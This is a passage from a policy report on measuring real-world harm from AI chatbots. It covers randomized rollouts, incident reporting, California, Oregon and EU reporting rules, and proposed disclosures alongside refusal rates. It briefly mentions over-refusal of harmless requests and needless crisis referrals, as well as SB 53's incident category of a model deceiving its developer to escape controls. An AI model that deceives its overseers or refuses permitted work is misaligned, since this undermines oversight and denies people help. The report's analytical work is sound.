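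A follow-up study without random assignment can't show whether the assistant caused an outcome. People who ask a chatbot about chest pain are more likely than others to have a heart attack, whatever it tells them. Companies that release a new model gradually could solve this by choosing at random which users receive it first. Researchers could then compare what happened to those users with what happened to users still waiting for it.

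A company could game a follow-up by inviting only its happiest users or by asking vague questions. Independent researchers should therefore choose the sample and write the questions.

### Incident reports with a denominator

Drug regulators collect reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and manufacturers, who don't have to prove that the drug was responsible before reporting. They look for patterns and can compare the number of reports with the number of people who took the drug.

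Public databases of AI incidents have the reports but usually lack that second number. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, for example, draws on news coverage. It can alert testers to a new kind of failure, but the number of entries depends partly on what journalists find interesting.

Suppose one assistant has 60 reports of serious harm among 30 million users and another has 20 among 2 million. The first has three times as many reports but a much lower rate, at 2 per million users compared with 10. Even these rates can mislead. If a tenth of the people harmed by the first assistant report it, compared with half for the second, both assistants have the same true rate of serious harm, 20 per million users.

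Reporting systems are cheap, and they can pick up harms that nobody thought to test for. They will miss harm to people who don't realise that a chatbot misled them. A company can also look safer by making its reporting form hard to find, so the public needs a way to report to a regulator directly.

### What the law requires companies to report

Twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026. According to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, all twelve require operators to detect users who express suicidal thoughts and refer them to help. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) also requires operators to report each year, from July 2027, how many times they referred a user to a crisis service. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires a similar public report. According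 to Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, Washington requires operators to put the number on their websites.

A count of referrals measures what the company does, so it is hard to interpret. It could rise because more users are in crisis, because the software detects them better, or because the software sends the hotline number to more people who don't need it. ChatGPT referred Raine many times, which would have made the count look better.

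California considered better measures in a July 2025 draft of the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), which would have required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts in users and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. Independent auditors would also have checked the platforms. TechNet, a trade group, argued that the reports and audits would be costly for general-purpose models without making users much safer. The final law dropped both counts and the audits, and it limits the annual report to the referral count and the company's protocols.

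In September 2026 California added Adam's Law, named after Raine. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported it. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), deals much more directly with the harms that refusal tests miss. From July 2027, operators must assess the risk of physical, financial and severe psychological harm to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot. If they allow children to use it, they must take reasonable measures to stop it from flattering them excessively or discouraging them from confiding in an adult.

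The law also requires operators to give outsiders a way to report incidents, and the state's attorney general must open another by 2028. If an operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must keep the relevant records for at least three years. Larger companies must have an independent audit by 2029 and must publish a summary. But the law doesn't require anyone to publish the number of children harmed.

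SB 53, California's law on the most powerful AI models, does require companies to report events. Developers have 15 days to tell the state about a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger, according to Counsel Stack. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds of incident:

- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident
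- death or injury after someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights
- death or injury after the developer loses control of a model
- a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, outside a test, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

A suicide after months of conversation, or a death from bad medical advice, would not normally fit any of these. The reports are also exempt from California's public records law, though the state must produce an anonymised summary every year from 2027.

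The European Union's rules have a lower threshold. The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, as the European Commission (2025) notes in draft guidance. Companies that sign the code of practice for these models have 10 days to report a death and 15 to report serious harm to someone's physical or mental health, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A single suicide could therefore count, though a company can report only the incidents it learns about.

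| Rule | What companies must report or publish | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Crisis referrals | Company actions |
| Oregon SB 1546 | Crisis referrals | Company actions |
| Washington HB 2225 | Crisis referrals | Company actions |
| California's Adam's Law | Child safety policies and audit summaries | No count required |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | Events, mostly extreme ones |
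| EU code of practice | Serious incidents, including single deaths | Events |

Unlike China's standard, these rules set no pass mark for refusals, but they also don't require a published rate of harm.

### Attribution, privacy, rarity and delay

Researchers can measure harm across large groups even when nobody can tell whether a chatbot caused a particular death. That uncertainty is common, and it is a serious problem for a court. But if researchers randomly assign two versions of an assistant to large groups and one group has more hospital admissions than chance would explain, the version probably made the difference, even if nobody can say which patients it affected. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident also covers harm that a system causes indirectly, so a company can't wait for proof that its model was the only cause.

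Privacy is a stronger objection. Most of YouTube's sampled videos were public, whereas people tell chatbots things they have told nobody else. Automated analysis reduces the intrusion. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic study that used privacy-preserving methods to analyze 250,000 US conversations with Claude from one week in September 2026, and found that about 0.51% concerned elections or voting. But automated analysis is subject to the classifier errors described above, so people still need to read some conversations to measure them. Companies could ask a random group of users for permission, then check whether those who agreed were typical by comparing how often their conversations were flagged with the rate for everyone else.

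All of these methods work less well when the harm is rare. Sampling more heavily from risky conversations helps, and companies could pool their data. For events as rare as a death, developers will probably learn more from investigating every known case in detail than from estimating a rate. For a catastrophe that has never happened, there are no outcomes to count, so developers have to rely on tests of what a model would do and how much it would help an attacker.

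The persuasion trial shows how long outcome studies take. The first participants enrolled in June 2026 and the paper appeared in late November. In the meantime, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and its successor. By the time a trial shows that a model harms people, the developer may have withdrawn it.

Slow studies can still improve the fast ones. If a trial found that people became more isolated when an assistant criticised their families, testers could check each new model for that criticism within a day. They would have to repeat the trial occasionally, because a measure that predicts harm in one model may not predict it in another, just as changes in cholesterol predicted the heart benefits of some drugs but not others.

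### What to publish beside a refusal rate

A note in the OECD's catalogue on the reject rate recommends pairing it with other figures, including harm rates. A company could publish six things alongside any refusal rate. Some developers and researchers already publish versions of the first three. The last three are this report's proposals, although the fourth draws on YouTube and the fifth on drug safety.

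1. How many prompts the test used, where they came from, how graders labelled mixed replies and which safeguards were running.
2. The over-refusal rate on harmless requests.
3. How many of the replies that weren't refusals were harmful, and how severe they were.
4. The prevalence of serious failures in a random sample of real conversations, with the margin of error and the error rates of any classifier. If graders found no failures, the company should give the upper bound of 3/n.
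5. The number of serious incidents reported to the company, the number of users in the same period and how people could make a report.
6. The results of any trial or follow-up that measured what happened to users, or a plain statement that the company has not done one.
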